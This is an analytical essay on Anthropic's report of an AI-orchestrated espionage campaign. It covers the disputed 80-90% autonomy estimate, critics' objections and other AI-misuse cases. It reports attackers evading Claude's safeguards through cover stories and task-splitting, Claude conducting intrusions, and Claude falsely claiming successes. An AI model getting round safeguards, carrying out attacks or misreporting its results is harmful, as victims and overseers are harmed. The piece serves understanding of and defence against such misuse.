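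AI share = AI time / (AI time + human time)

For the break-in, the AI's share of the total time is lowest with the shortest AI time and the longest human time, which gives 60 / (60 + 10), or 86 percent. The highest share is 240 / (240 + 2), or 99 percent. The database example also gives 86 to 99 percent. If longer jobs need longer reviews, so that short times pair with short and long with long, the share is about 95 to 97 percent in both examples.

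Anthropic did not make these calculations, and they do not reproduce its range. People would have to spend between 27 minutes and an hour on a four-hour job for the AI's share to fall to between 80 and 90 percent. Anthropic may have counted human work that the examples leave out, or it may not have measured the work in time.

Time is a poor measure of the AI's share of the work. Anthropic could not see how long the operator worked between messages, and some of the hours credited to Claude may have been spent waiting for older software to run. If Claude starts a network scanner and waits 40 minutes for the output, this calculation credits the AI with all 40. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) called the time an agent works before stopping "an imperfect proxy for autonomy", partly because a better model can finish the same work sooner. If Claude had needed ten minutes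 for the break-in instead of an hour, and the operator had still needed ten, the AI's share would have dropped from 86 to 50 percent with no change in who did what.

The database example is more useful as evidence of how long the agent worked without a person. Anthropic found that the median stretch of work in ordinary interactive use of Claude Code lasted about 45 seconds. In late September 2025, soon after the campaign came to light, at most one stretch in a thousand lasted 25 minutes or more. Two to six hours before a human review is far longer. The comparison is not exact, because the attackers' scaffold could join many short stretches together by automatically sending Claude its next task.

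### Counting the work in other ways

Neither example includes building the scaffold, which Klein told CyberScoop was the "human intensive" part. Suppose that took 600 human hours (an invented figure), and each target then took ten hours of Claude's time and half an hour of a person's. The AI's share is 95 percent if the building time is left out. Spread over 30 targets, the building time adds 20 human hours to each, and the AI's share falls to 33 percent. Over 300 targets, it adds two hours to each, and the share is 80 percent.

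The hours spent building the scaffold matter a great deal when asking whether an AI could mount such a campaign from nothing, but much less when asking how much effort the next attack takes once the scaffold exists. A later attacker might not have to build one. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that public attack frameworks such as PentAGI gave anyone who downloaded them much of the same scaffolding.

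A count of requests would make the AI's share look larger. If an attack on Harrow Freight involved 2,000 AI requests and six human instructions, the AI's share would be 99.7 percent. But that share depends heavily on how finely the scaffold divides the work. If the scaffold had Claude test passwords in batches of ten instead of one at a time, the same attack would involve far fewer requests.

Measuring the labour replaced gives a figure closer to Anthropic's range. Klein estimated that the work would have taken about ten people. The AI would then have replaced 90 percent of the team if one operator remained, or 80 percent if two did. Anthropic did not say that it reached its figure this way, so the match may be a coincidence.

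The AI's share of decisions depends on which decisions are counted. People gave every final approval at the decision gates Anthropic named, so the AI's share of those was zero. Its share of smaller choices, such as which service to examine next, was presumably very high. A count of human interventions can also mislead, because it gives a question that could save an attack the same weight as a message that changes nothing. Klein listed both "are you sure?" and "Thank you for this information" among the things operators said to Claude, according to Technology Magazine (2026).

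Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) used a clearer method on about 400,000 ordinary Claude Code sessions. An AI classifier read each session, listed the meaningful decisions, and attributed each one to the user or to Claude. It separated planning decisions, such as what to build, from execution decisions, such as which commands to run. On average, users made about 70 percent of the planning decisions and 20 percent of the execution decisions.

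In everyday programming, Claude makes about 80 percent of the decisions about how to do the work. This baseline makes 80 to 90 percent of "tactical work" look less extraordinary, although decisions are not the same as work and the classifier can be wrong. Someone who asks for a new login page and leaves the code to Claude delegates in much the same way. The espionage campaign was unusual in the kind of work people delegated and how long they left the agent to do it alone.

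A high AI share may not mean the attacker was unskilled. In the same study, each instruction set off about five actions by Claude in typical novice sessions and 12 in expert sessions. The gap remained when Anthropic controlled for the type and value of the task, among other factors. Experts may be able to hand over more of the work because they can specify what they want and recognise a bad result.

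### The corrected request rate

The argument from speed became weaker when Anthropic corrected its summary post. An edit note dated 14 November 2025 changed the rate from thousands of requests per second to thousands of requests, often several per second. The new rate is roughly a thousandth of the old one and matches the full report. Technology Magazine still printed the old figure in its January 2026 issue.

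At five requests per second, 3,000 requests take ten minutes, so the corrected description is consistent with a short burst, although Anthropic called the rate "sustained". It also doesn't require any single instance of Claude to work especially fast, since 30 instances each sending one request every ten seconds would send three per second in total.

Even the corrected rate is too fast for one person to type each request, so it is good evidence that software sent them. Anthropic wrote that the tempo "proves the use of an autonomous model rather than interactive assistance". Speed alone doesn't prove this, because a program working through a fixed list could send requests just as quickly. Anthropic also argued that far more data went into Claude than text came out, but a person who gave Claude a huge file of stolen records and asked for the administrators' names would produce the same imbalance.

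### Automation and autonomy

A port scanner is a program that checks which of a computer's numbered network ports respond. If Harrow's attacker spends 30 seconds typing the command and the scanner runs for two hours, the scanner accounts for 99.6 percent of the time, a higher share than any in Anthropic's two examples. It also works faster than any person could. Yet nobody would call it an autonomous hacker, because it only checks the addresses and ports it was given.

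Critics made this objection about the campaign as a whole. According to Ars Technica, many researchers compared AI's contribution to hacking with that of Metasploit, a package for running known exploits, and SEToolkit, which helps attackers deceive people into giving them access. Ars Technica wrote that these tools have been useful for years but did not meaningfully increase hackers' capabilities or the severity of their attacks. Jen Easterly, a former director of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, wrote that outsiders still did not know which tasks AI had truly accelerated and which standard tools could have done, CyberScoop reported.

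The best reply is that Claude interpreted what it found and chose what to do next. A fair test is whether a fixed program could have done the same on a network its author had never seen. A scanner might have found the flaw in the break-in example, but it would not have written and tested code tailored to that flaw, as Claude did. Anthropic reported that, inside the networks, Claude worked out which stolen credentials opened which services and used the results to decide where to look next, a decision that older tools leave to a person.

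The reply is weaker for the choices between stages. Anthropic credited the scaffold's "orchestration logic" with managing the transitions, and people decided whether the attack could continue. Claude's interpretations were also sometimes wrong. The evidence is therefore stronger for autonomy within a stage, where Claude had a goal and some freedom in how to reach it, than for autonomy over the whole attack. A stronger test would replace Claude with fixed rules in the same scaffold and count how many intrusions still succeeded. Anthropic did not publish such a comparison.

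Anthropic still mixed the two ideas in its later reporting. In September 2026 it described a range of autonomy from conversation, through operations where a person made each targeting decision, to multi-agent frameworks that worked for hours or days with minimal human input. In the same passage it mentioned scheduled jobs that renewed stolen access tokens with no human involvement, a task that a timer and a short script could do without any judgment.

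Automation can still be dangerous without much autonomy. TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked* quoted a researcher at the security company Sophos who said defenders faced nothing new but had much less time to notice an attack and respond. Anthropic also called autonomy and harm "separate axes", because a person had directed every step in several of the most serious break-ins it reported that September.

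### Why the last 10 percent can matter

The work that remains with people limits how much they gain from automating the rest. If an AI takes over 80 percent of a job and does its part instantly, the whole job goes at most five times faster. At 90 percent the limit is ten times, and at 99 percent it is a hundred. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Anthropic ran into this limit when Claude produced so much code that human review became the bottleneck. In the espionage campaign, a task finished at 6 p.m. could wait 15 hours for a two-minute approval if the operator had gone home.

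Human checks can also decide whether an attack works. As an invented example, suppose people check an operation at five points. At each point there is an independent 30 percent chance that Claude has made an error that would ruin the operation, and the people catch every such error. Without the checks, the operation would succeed only about 17 percent as often (0.7 to the fifth power), even though the checks may have taken just a few minutes. If the chance of an error at each point were 5 percent, the operation would still succeed about 77 percent as often without them. Anthropic did not publish Claude's error rate, so nobody outside the company can tell which case is closer to the real campaign.

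At a 17 percent success rate, an operator who removed the gates would need about six times as many attempts to get the same number of successes. That might suit a criminal who scans thousands of gateways and doesn't care which company pays, but it would suit a spy much less, because there may be only one ministry worth entering.

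## What did outside researchers dispute?

Anthropic published its report on the espionage campaign on 13 November 2025, and by the next day security researchers were publicly criticising it. Some called it "made up", according to Digitpatrox's *Anthropic claims of Claude AI-automated cyberattacks met with doubt*, a repost of a BleepingComputer article. But most critics who gave their names accepted that some kind of attack had happened. They complained that outsiders could not check Anthropic's account, or that it exaggerated what the AI had done.

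### Missing indicators of compromise

Kevin Beaumont, an independent security researcher in Britain, made the most common objection in a LinkedIn post on 14 November. He wrote that the report had no indicators of compromise and that defenders could already detect the off-the-shelf techniques it described. "In terms of actionable intelligence, there's nothing in the report," he concluded, as CyberScoop reported.

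Two days later, an offensive security specialist who goes by djnn listed what such reports usually contain, according to The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts*. The list included web domains, file fingerprints, the attackers' tools and a mapping to the MITRE ATT&CK catalogue. Anthropic had mentioned network scanners and password crackers without naming any.

Toby Murray of the University of Melbourne explained in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* (2025) why defenders need published indicators. Without them, Harrow Freight could find a strange login in its gateway's records but be unable to connect it to the spies. Murray pointed out that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and its foreign partners had recently published detailed indicators for another Chinese espionage operation.

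Klein told CyberScoop in response that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with technology firms, research labs and others with which it had information-sharing agreements, but did not want to give them to the general public. Publishing an address tells attackers which of their machines investigators have found, though Klein did not give that reason in the remarks CyberScoop quoted.

Beaumont wrote on Mastodon that existing detections would probably work against the tools involved, and that the lack of indicators suggested Anthropic did not want people to "call out" the company over this. If he was right, the campaign gave defenders little new to detect, but that would not show that the AI did less of the work. Network addresses show where an attack came from and file fingerprints show which program ran, whether Claude or a person typed the command.

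On 8 October 2025, the security firm Volexity published a report on a group it calls UTA0388. According to The Stack, Volexity published indicators and assessed with high confidence that the group used language models. But it had to infer the AI use from the group's nonsensical decisions, its pace and the variety of its campaigns, and it warned that no single piece of evidence was conclusive. Similarly, indicators from Anthropic would have helped victims confirm the break-ins, but outsiders would still have needed other evidence to judge how much of the work the AI did.

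On 14 November, Jen Easterly, the former US cybersecurity official, credited Anthropic for disclosing the attacks but wrote that outsiders did not know how the chains of agents had operated, how often people had stepped in or how reliable the results were. She suggested that prompts, code samples and examples of failures would help. A redacted log of a single intrusion, with each instruction and human approval marked, would have done more to settle the argument about autonomy than a long list of addresses.

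### Better results than other users get

Tentler told Ars Technica that he refused to believe attackers could make models "jump through hoops that nobody else can". Ars Technica added that security researchers and developers of legitimate software kept reporting only incremental gains from AI. If skilled people with honest purposes could not get a model to carry out long chains of tasks, either the attackers had found a better method or Anthropic had exaggerated what the AI did.

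Tentler complained that ordinary users had to put up with flattery, refusals and hallucinations. The attackers reduced the refusals by lying about who they were and splitting up the work. When Murray asked Claude Code directly for a hacking program, it refused, but he noted that people had been using role-play to get round such refusals since the early days of ChatGPT. A researcher who asks directly may well be refused more often than an attacker with a cover story. Anthropic reported that the attackers got hallucinations too.

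The attackers also needed less reliability than most programmers do. A company that updates its booking system with AI-written code needs nearly every change to work. An attacker with 30 targets can get something valuable from a few successes, as long as the failures take little effort and do not expose the operation. Anthropic's Logan Graham told the House Committee on Homeland Security that the attackers had invested significant resources in getting round his company's safeguards and detection.

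By November 2025, others had achieved similar results. CyberScoop reported that an AI tool from the startup XBOW had topped leaderboards earlier that year at companies such as HackerOne, which pay researchers for finding security flaws. Researchers at New York University had used a publicly available version of ChatGPT to build a framework similar to the spies', and had automated large parts of a ransomware attack. Neither example shows an AI breaking into a government agency under real conditions, but they are strong evidence that others could get this kind of work out of a model.

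Heise's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack* supported a more cautious view, saying that software such as Hexstrike, which lets AI agents operate more than 150 security tools, still needs intensive human intervention and expertise. Murray thought readers should be wary of Anthropic's claims because the attackers seemed to have got Claude Code to work more reliably than it usually does. This is the strongest version of Tentler's point, but outsiders cannot test it without knowing how often Claude failed.

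### Experts who found the account plausible

Murray also argued that the basic account was believable because many common intrusion tasks are similar enough to programming that a coding agent should be able to do them. Seun Ajao of Manchester Metropolitan University said in Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack* that several of Anthropic's details "ring true", including the splitting of tasks to get past safeguards, the need to correct false findings and the small share of targets the attackers compromised. He still thought the story was probably overstated.

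Mike Wilkes, who teaches at Columbia University and New York University, accepted more of Anthropic's case. He called the attacks trivial but thought it significant that the AI had largely driven the orchestration. He told Live Science that people who dismissed the content of the attacks were missing this. On this view, the attacks were newsworthy because an AI was largely operating the familiar tools, even if Beaumont was right that the attackers were not inventing anything new.

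Katerina Mitrokotsa, a cybersecurity professor at the University of St. Gallen, doubted the 90 percent figure and preferred to call the operation "a hybrid model". Her description of what the AI and the people each did is very close to Anthropic's, so she and Anthropic disagreed mostly about whether to call it autonomy. She also disputed what the AI added, arguing that existing frameworks and scripts could achieve similar efficiencies.

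In a New York Times article carried by The Star, James Corera of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute said the campaign was not fully automated but showed that hackers could hand large parts of their work to AI.

### The low success rate

The attackers broke into only a handful of the roughly 30 organisations they targeted. Ars Technica asked what good it did to automate so much of the work if so few attacks succeeded, and whether more traditional methods would have worked better. Murray suggested that Claude's false reports of success might explain the failures.

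A low success rate is evidence about effectiveness, and it is evidence about autonomy only if the attempts failed because Claude could not continue without a person to correct it. Anthropic did not explain why individual attempts failed, so outsiders cannot tell whether Claude made mistakes, the targets had good defences or the operators gave up.

The rate also has no baseline for comparison, because Anthropic did not report how often the same group succeeded without Claude or how well protected the targets were. Anthropic may have cut some attacks short by banning the attackers' accounts.

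AI could be useful to attackers even if it lowers their success rate, which may answer Ars Technica's question about usefulness. Suppose, using invented figures, that a team of ten attacks ten organisations and gets into three, while one operator with an AI agent attacks 30 and gets into four. The success rate falls from 30 to 13 percent, but break-ins per person rise from 0.3 to four. Klein expressed a similar worry when he told CyberScoop that the human operator could "scale themselves fairly dramatically". For a group that cares about one particular ministry, though, the lower success rate could mean the AI isn't worth using.

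The count of successes depends on Anthropic's own account. Anthropic wrote that its investigation had "validated" the handful of intrusions but did not describe how. The method matters because Claude sometimes claimed successes it had not achieved. *Anthropic Cyberattack Report Sparks Controversy*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, raised the possibility that the model had invented some of the information it supposedly stole. Confirmation from the victims' own records would rule that out. Anthropic wrote that it had notified affected organisations where appropriate, but did not say whether any had checked their records and confirmed its findings.

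### The attribution to China

In its full report, Anthropic stated as fact that a Chinese state-sponsored group had run the campaign. The New York Times and BBC's *AI firm claims Chinese spies used its tech to automate cyber attacks* both noted that the report did not disclose how Anthropic had identified the hackers.

Anthropic gave its reasons in interviews instead. Besides the attackers' choice of targets and working hours, Klein told CyberScoop that their infrastructure and behaviour overlapped with those of earlier Chinese state-sponsored groups, and that they had apparently stopped work during a Chinese holiday. He added that he could not disclose everything. Working hours and holidays are easier for an impostor to imitate, so the overlap with known groups is potentially the best of this evidence, but other investigators need the addresses and methods to assess it.

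Two researchers thought Claude was a strange choice for a Chinese group. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, told CyberScoop that a state-sponsored Chinese hacker would do better to build something in-house, because American AI companies are likely to notice misuse. She suggested that the attackers wanted Washington to see what they could do. The Stack reported that a security researcher known as the Grugq asked why China's hackers had to use Anthropic if the country was doing so well in AI.

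Their surprise is weak evidence against the attribution. According to the BBC, OpenAI and Microsoft had already reported in February 2024 that five state-affiliated groups, some of them from China, were using OpenAI's services. Spies may use whichever tool works best. Even if Saade was right that the attackers wanted publicity, they would still have been Chinese, and that motive fits poorly with Graham's testimony that they used a sophisticated network to avoid detection.

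China's government denied involvement in general terms. In *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian's Regular Press Conference on November 14, 2025* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2025), a Bloomberg reporter asked about the case but described it as a campaign against Anthropic itself. Lin answered that he was not familiar with the specifics. He dismissed "groundless accusations" and said that China opposes hacking, fights it in accordance with the law, and rejects smears made under the pretext of cybersecurity. He did not address any specific evidence, of which Anthropic had published very little.

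Anthropic's wording also changed between documents. In its summary post, Anthropic presented the attribution as an assessment made "with high confidence", which leaves room for error. It did not mention the attribution in the edit note that corrected the request rate a day later. In December, Graham told Congress that the Chinese Communist Party had sponsored the group. In September 2026, Anthropic called the operation "a suspected state-sponsored campaign". That may be house style rather than a retreat, because Anthropic used "suspected" for state groups in general in that report.

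Anthropic's account of what Claude did could still be right even if the company named the wrong country. The attackers' identity matters more for estimating uplift. A well-funded intelligence service could probably have carried out much of the campaign without Claude, so the model's contribution would look larger if a smaller group without such resources was responsible.

### Motive and track record

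Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Anthropic of wanting rules that would hurt its competitors. He was replying to Chris Murphy, a Democratic senator who had called for AI regulation to become a national priority "tomorrow", according to Axios' *The age of AI-powered cyberattacks is here* (2025). LeCun told Murphy he was being "played by people who want regulatory capture", The Stack reported. He claimed Anthropic was using dubious studies to frighten people so that governments would regulate open-source models out of existence. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, had made a similar accusation against Anthropic in October, before the report came out.

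Other critics suspected that the report was a sales pitch. The security researcher Daniel Card called it "marketing guff", and the BBC noted that both AI companies and security companies benefit from stories about AI hackers. Anthropic recommended that security teams try using AI for defence, and it sells AI they could use for this.

Anthropic had an interest in how people received the story, which is a reason to discount phrases such as "fundamental shift" and to ask for more evidence before accepting a flattering number. That interest does not show that the company invented the events. Admitting that spies had fooled Claude and used it against government agencies was embarrassing for Anthropic, although it also advertised how capable Claude was.

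The report's recommendations give little support to LeCun's specific charge. Anthropic called for AI-assisted defence, sharing of threat information and stronger safeguards, and did not ask for limits on open models. The campaign used a closed model that Anthropic controlled. Still, a reader could conclude that open models should be limited, as LeCun feared, because no company can ban the account of someone who runs one on their own computer. LeCun also had an interest in the matter, since Meta, his employer, had released open models.

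Anthropic's past claims may be better evidence of its reliability than its motives are. The Stack noted that in 2024 Jason Clinton, then Anthropic's chief information security officer, claimed that the company's Opus model could find complex security flaws in source code with "trivial prompting". The security researcher Sean Heelan pointed out that in the published example the model appeared to have made up both a flaw and its fix. Clinton replied that he had written the post for a broad, non-expert audience. This exchange and the wrong request rate in the November post are good reasons to check Anthropic's technical claims carefully, particularly in its posts for general readers.

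### What officials heard, and what others confirmed

Anthropic notified authorities and industry partners, and Congress soon took up the case. On 26 November, the House Committee on Homeland Security (2025) wrote to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, citing the company's disclosures and press coverage. The committee announced in *Homeland Republicans Request Anthropic, Google, Quantum Xchange Testimony* (2025) that it had asked Anthropic, Google and Quantum Xchange to send representatives to a hearing. Senators Hassan and Ernst also relied on Anthropic's report when they wrote to the National Cyber Director about the threat.

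At the hearing on 17 December, Graham repeated the 80 to 90 percent estimate under oath. He also said the attackers had misused Claude and had not broken into Anthropic's own systems. Lying to Congress is a serious risk for a company, so the testimony makes it less likely that Anthropic made up the estimate. But the testimony came from the same company and drew on the same investigation as the original estimate.

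Officials and experts who believed Anthropic added no evidence by repeating its account, and some made it less accurate. Josh Brecheen, who chaired one of the two subcommittees, said the attack had shown that complex campaigns could run with "little to no human interaction", although Graham testified that the operation needed a human operator to progress. Rob T. Lee, in *The AI-Powered Attack That Breaks Our Detection Model*, an article for the security training organisation SANS, treated the campaign as real and said it had about 30 US targets, but Anthropic had written that the targets were in several countries.

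None of the officials, journalists or researchers quoted here cited independent confirmation from a victim that found traces of the attack in its own records, a government agency that investigated it, a security firm that recognised the attackers' infrastructure, or another AI developer that caught the same group on its service. Such confirmation may exist in private, since Anthropic says it shared indicators with other companies. The critics did not quote any recipient who had publicly called the indicators worthless, but confidentiality agreements could explain the silence.

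Anthropic's 2026 publications cannot fill this gap. The June study by Guru and colleagues added details of the campaign, and in September Anthropic reported that the spies' way of working had "proliferated" among the attackers it investigated. Both are useful accounts from people who could see the evidence, but they rely on Anthropic's view of its own service.

The September report addressed part of Beaumont's complaint by including indicators of compromise for newer cases. One was a Russian espionage operation that spread malware through hotel Wi-Fi. For that case, Anthropic could also point to a July 2026 Microsoft Threat Intelligence report on the same method of theft and malware delivery, so readers can compare the two companies' accounts of that method. When the September report's overview mentioned the Chinese campaign, it cited only Anthropic's own work.

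## Were these campaigns typical of AI misuse?

Neither campaign resembled most of the AI-assisted hacking that developers reported in 2025. In the other cases, people usually asked a model for advice or had it write a tool, then broke into systems themselves. Most of the evidence comes from threat reports by the developers, who choose which cases to publish, so it shows the range of misuse better than it shows how common each kind is.

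### Advice and tools

Anthropic's August 2025 report on the extortion campaign also described four other cases of hacking or malware. The most serious was a nine-month operation against Vietnamese critical infrastructure by an actor that Anthropic judged to be Chinese. The actor appears to have compromised major telecommunications providers, government databases and agricultural management systems. Claude wrote scanning tools, helped with password cracking, analysed reconnaissance results and planned lateral movement. Anthropic described Claude as an adviser, developer and analyst, and did not report that it ran commands inside a victim's network.

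This actor used Claude for 12 of the 14 tactics in the MITRE ATT&CK catalogue, one fewer than the espionage group. A model can evidently help with almost every stage of an attack while a person carries it out.

In two of the other cases, Claude wrote malware. A seller based in Britain used Claude to build ransomware kits priced from $400 to $1,200, and apparently could not have written the encryption or fixed faults without it. A Russian-speaking developer understood the inner workings of Windows but relied heavily on Claude to write the code. Anthropic did not report that Claude acted inside a network in either case. The seller's case shows more clearly than either campaign that AI can supply skills a criminal lacks, although making ransomware for sale is a different job from running an intrusion.

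The fourth case involved no AI help. A North Korean group opened four accounts in October 2024. Anthropic's automated systems banned two of them immediately, and the group abandoned the other two without entering a prompt.

Much of the rest of the August report was about fraud. For example, North Korean workers used Claude to get and keep remote jobs at technology companies that did not know who they had hired. Claude did much of the work there too, but it was mostly ordinary web programming.

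OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), published in October, covered three cyber cases, in which its models advised people and wrote code:

- Russian-speaking criminals used ChatGPT to write and debug parts of malware, including code for stealing passwords. The models refused openly malicious requests, so the criminals asked for harmless-looking pieces and probably assembled them elsewhere. OpenAI stated that they had not used its models to run their tools.
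- Korean-language operators got help with malware components and drafted phishing emails, which trick people into giving away passwords or opening malicious files. OpenAI did not report its models acting inside a network.
- A Chinese-language group used ChatGPT to write phishing emails in several languages and to debug its tools. Again, OpenAI reported no action inside a network.

The Chinese-language group overlapped with UTA0388, whose use of language models Volexity had inferred from the attacks themselves. OpenAI could see the accounts, and the email address behind at least one of them had reportedly been used to send phishing messages. OpenAI and Volexity therefore reached the same conclusion from different evidence. Outsiders have no comparable check on the espionage campaign.

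In its summary of the October report, OpenAI wrote that attackers "bolt AI onto old playbooks" to move faster, without gaining new offensive abilities. The espionage campaign also used familiar techniques, but it differed from these cases in who carried them out. The Chinese-language group was also looking into further automation with DeepSeek, a Chinese company's model, but OpenAI could not confirm whether the group went ahead.

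Besides break-ins, the ten cases in OpenAI's June 2025 report included covert influence operations, comment spam and job scams. Between February 2024 and October 2025, OpenAI reported more than 40 networks of abusive accounts across all these kinds of misuse.

### Malware that calls a model

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) appeared on 5 November, eight days before Anthropic's report on the espionage campaign. It listed five malware families with AI features. Google had seen three of them in real operations and classed the other two as experimental.

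The clearest case of a model's output running on victims' machines was PROMPTSTEAL, which the Russian state group APT28 used against Ukraine. The program poses as an image generator while sending a fixed request to Qwen2.5-Coder, an openly available model, for commands to collect system information and copy documents. It runs whatever commands the model returns and sends the results to the attackers.

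The model's commands ran on the victim's computer, but the model decided very little because the malware's developers had already chosen what to look for and which folders to search. Google did not describe the model reading the results and choosing what to do next, as Claude did in the espionage campaign.

QUIETVAULT, which steals software developers' access tokens, came somewhat closer to using an agent. It prompts AI tools already installed on the victim's computer to search for other secrets. FRUITSHELL, the third family in real use, contains prompts meant to get it past AI-based security products, but it does not use a model to carry out the attack. PROMPTFLUX, one of the experimental families, uses Google's Gemini model to rewrite its own code so that antivirus software will not recognise it. Its developer had switched off the function that would install the new code, and Google found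 that the malware could not yet compromise a network.

People who misused Gemini directly mostly wanted advice and code. One suspected Chinese actor asked how to use access tokens it held for a cloud service and sought help with several stages of an intrusion, including lateral movement. An Iranian group pasted in a script that contained its control server's address and an encryption key, which helped Google disrupt the campaign. Google did not report Gemini operating inside a victim's network in these cases.

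Google Threat Intelligence Group opened its report by saying that attackers no longer used AI "just for productivity gains", but its comments on several of the Gemini cases described the benefit as productivity rather than new capabilities. The opening line fits the new malware better than the wider range of misuse. The group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), covering the last quarter of 2025, still found the main gains in reconnaissance, deceiving people and writing malware.

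### The PromptLock mix-up

The other experimental family on Google's list was PromptLock. On 27 August 2025 the security company ESET (2025) announced it as "the first AI-powered ransomware". ESET had found samples on VirusTotal, a site where people upload suspicious files for antivirus scanning. It had not seen PromptLock used in an attack, and it already described the program as a proof of concept in the announcement.

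PromptLock was a research prototype from New York University. According to CyberScoop's *NYU team behind AI-powered malware dubbed ‘PromptLock’*, lead researcher Md Raz said his team had uploaded it during final testing and ESET found it without knowing its origin. He said the coverage became widespread because PromptLock was presented as "in the wild", meaning in use by real attackers. The program does not work outside a laboratory, according to NYU Tandon's *The crazy, true story behind the first AI-powered ransomware*.

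*Ransomware 3.0* (Raz, Udeshi and colleagues, 2025) described a prototype that carried instructions in plain English instead of ready-made malicious code. The prototype sent a model one task at a time and ran the short program the model wrote for it. The model then read the log and suggested corrections if something had failed. The tasks were to survey the computer, find valuable files, choose whether to steal, encrypt or destroy them, and write a ransom note.

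They tested it on a personal computer, a company server and a small industrial controller. Each machine had ten sets of 200 to 500 files, with ten sensitive files hidden in each set. They used two openly available OpenAI models, with 20 billion and 120 billion parameters. The smaller model identified 63 percent of the sensitive files and the larger one 69 percent. Both did much worse on the industrial controller, where they identified 38 and 48 percent.

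The larger model was better at finding sensitive files but often refused to extract their contents. It completed the extraction in only 10 to 40 percent of runs, depending on the machine, compared with 90 to 100 percent for the smaller model. On the company server, encryption worked in 90 percent of the larger model's runs and 80 percent of the smaller model's. On the personal computer, copying the files out worked in 70 percent of the larger model's runs and 50 percent of the smaller model's.

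The prototype ran without human help once started, so it needed less human involvement than either of the two campaigns Anthropic reported. But the researchers assumed that the attacker had already infected the machine. They also excluded gaining higher privileges, avoiding security software and spreading through a network, which are the stages that make it hard to take over a company's whole network. At Harrow Freight, the prototype would have started on one clerk's computer and stayed there. The researchers had also fixed the order of the tasks and put an outline of the encryption code in the instructions. The experiment therefore shows that a model can run part of an extortion attack unattended, but not the whole attack.

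After the researchers got in touch, ESET updated its article on 3 September but maintained that it had found the first known case of AI-powered ransomware. That claim is defensible only if a laboratory prototype counts as a case. The same year, Google announced the first malware it had seen querying a language model in live operations, and Anthropic announced the first reported espionage campaign orchestrated by AI. All three claims could be true because they concern different things, but a headline about "the first AI attack" doesn't distinguish between them.

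ESET had a file but no evidence that anyone had used it. Anthropic could more easily tell an attack from an experiment because it had records of people using Claude against real organisations, although the spies' cover story meant it still had to make a judgment.

### A year of banned accounts

The closest thing to a count is a June 2026 study by Guru and colleagues of 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. These were only some of the banned accounts, chosen because the researchers knew enough about each one to match its activity to the MITRE ATT&CK catalogue. They also scored each account on Anthropic's own risk scale.

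The most common use was developing capabilities. Of the 574 accounts (69 percent) that did this, nearly all worked on malware. About 65 percent of accounts used Claude to disguise files or code. Only 54 accounts (6.5 percent) used it for lateral movement, as both 2025 campaigns did. Lateral movement made up 0.7 percent of the 13,873 recorded actions.

Access to an agent does not explain the gap, because 80 percent of the accounts had misused Claude Code, which is an agent, and still used it mainly for preparation. The share that let Claude move through a network may be even lower than 6.5 percent, since the catalogue does not record whether the AI carried out the technique or gave advice about it.

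Guru and colleagues also found that the share of accounts with a medium risk score or higher rose from 33 percent in the first half of the year to 56 percent in the second. They took this as a sign that AI was helping attackers do more dangerous work, but acknowledged that better detection may have contributed.

Better detection could produce the entire rise. Suppose 1,000 people misuse Claude in each half-year, and 200 of them are higher-risk. In the first half, Anthropic catches 80 of the 800 lower-risk people and 40 of the 200 higher-risk ones, so a third of those caught are higher-risk. In the second half, it again catches 80 lower-risk people, but a new detector helps it catch 100 higher-risk ones. The higher-risk share of those caught rises to 56 percent, although the share among everyone misusing Claude is still 20 percent.

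These numbers are invented, but Anthropic did improve its detection during the study. After finding the extortion campaign, it started building a classifier for that type of activity, along with another detection method, and announced this in August 2025, near the midpoint of the study. If the new tools worked, the second half of the study should include more accounts that used Claude hands-on in a victim's network, even if such attacks had not become more common.

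Some evidence pointed to a real change. Searches for user accounts on compromised systems rose by 8.9 percent between the two halves and automated exfiltration rose by 6.2 percent, while capability development fell by 12 percent, so the rise didn't come only from scoring the same activity higher. But detecting more intrusions would shift the mix of techniques in the same way, so these figures could reflect either a change in attackers or a change in who got caught.

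The selection of accounts creates a similar problem for the 6.5 percent. Someone who is banned after asking one question about malware may leave too little information for the study, which would make hands-on intrusions look more common than they are. A skilled attacker who splits the work into harmless-looking tasks may escape notice, which would make these intrusions look rarer. Attackers who used other companies' models are also missing. The percentages describe only the accounts that Anthropic caught and had enough information to study, so they cannot show how often attackers overall used AI in these ways.

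The accounts that used Claude for lateral movement had an average risk score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all accounts. Guru and colleagues gave lateral movement one of the highest risk weights in their scoring, so part of this gap may come from how they built the scale. The gap is not independent evidence that these attackers did more harm.

### Did the method spread?

Anthropic published its next full threat report in September 2026, covering operations it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. It claimed that the espionage campaign's way of working had spread to every class of actor it investigated, from state services to lone individuals. It also warned that the published cases "aren't typical misuse" and that it had chosen the most notable and novel ones.

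One of the most extensive was a Russian espionage operation, GTG-20006, which Anthropic linked to the group known as Midnight Blizzard. It targeted more than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. Its AI agents checked whether security products had detected its malware, and rewrote any detected malware until it evaded them. Claude also ran commands on victims' systems, collected credentials and moved between machines under the operator's direction.

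Anthropic cited this case as an example of growing autonomy, but also said a person made every targeting decision. These descriptions can both be right, because the agents rebuilt the malware largely on their own while a person directed the intrusions. Otherwise, the operator stepped in mainly to adjust the instructions for the automated work.

Anthropic also described several criminal groups it suspected of links to ShinyHunters, a collective known for stealing data and threatening to publish it. Most of their intrusions started with stolen credentials. In one case, they breached a software provider and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. They then copied more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 organisations in about 34 hours. In another attack, they went from one stolen token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in roughly three hours.

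Anthropic says AI agents "performed nearly all of the work" in the token theft. Like the 80 to 90 percent estimate, this phrase does not specify a unit of work. Nor does it show who chose the software provider or decided what to do with the data. Across its cyber cases, Anthropic found that people were still heavily involved in choosing targets, making money from the results and reviewing what the agents had found.

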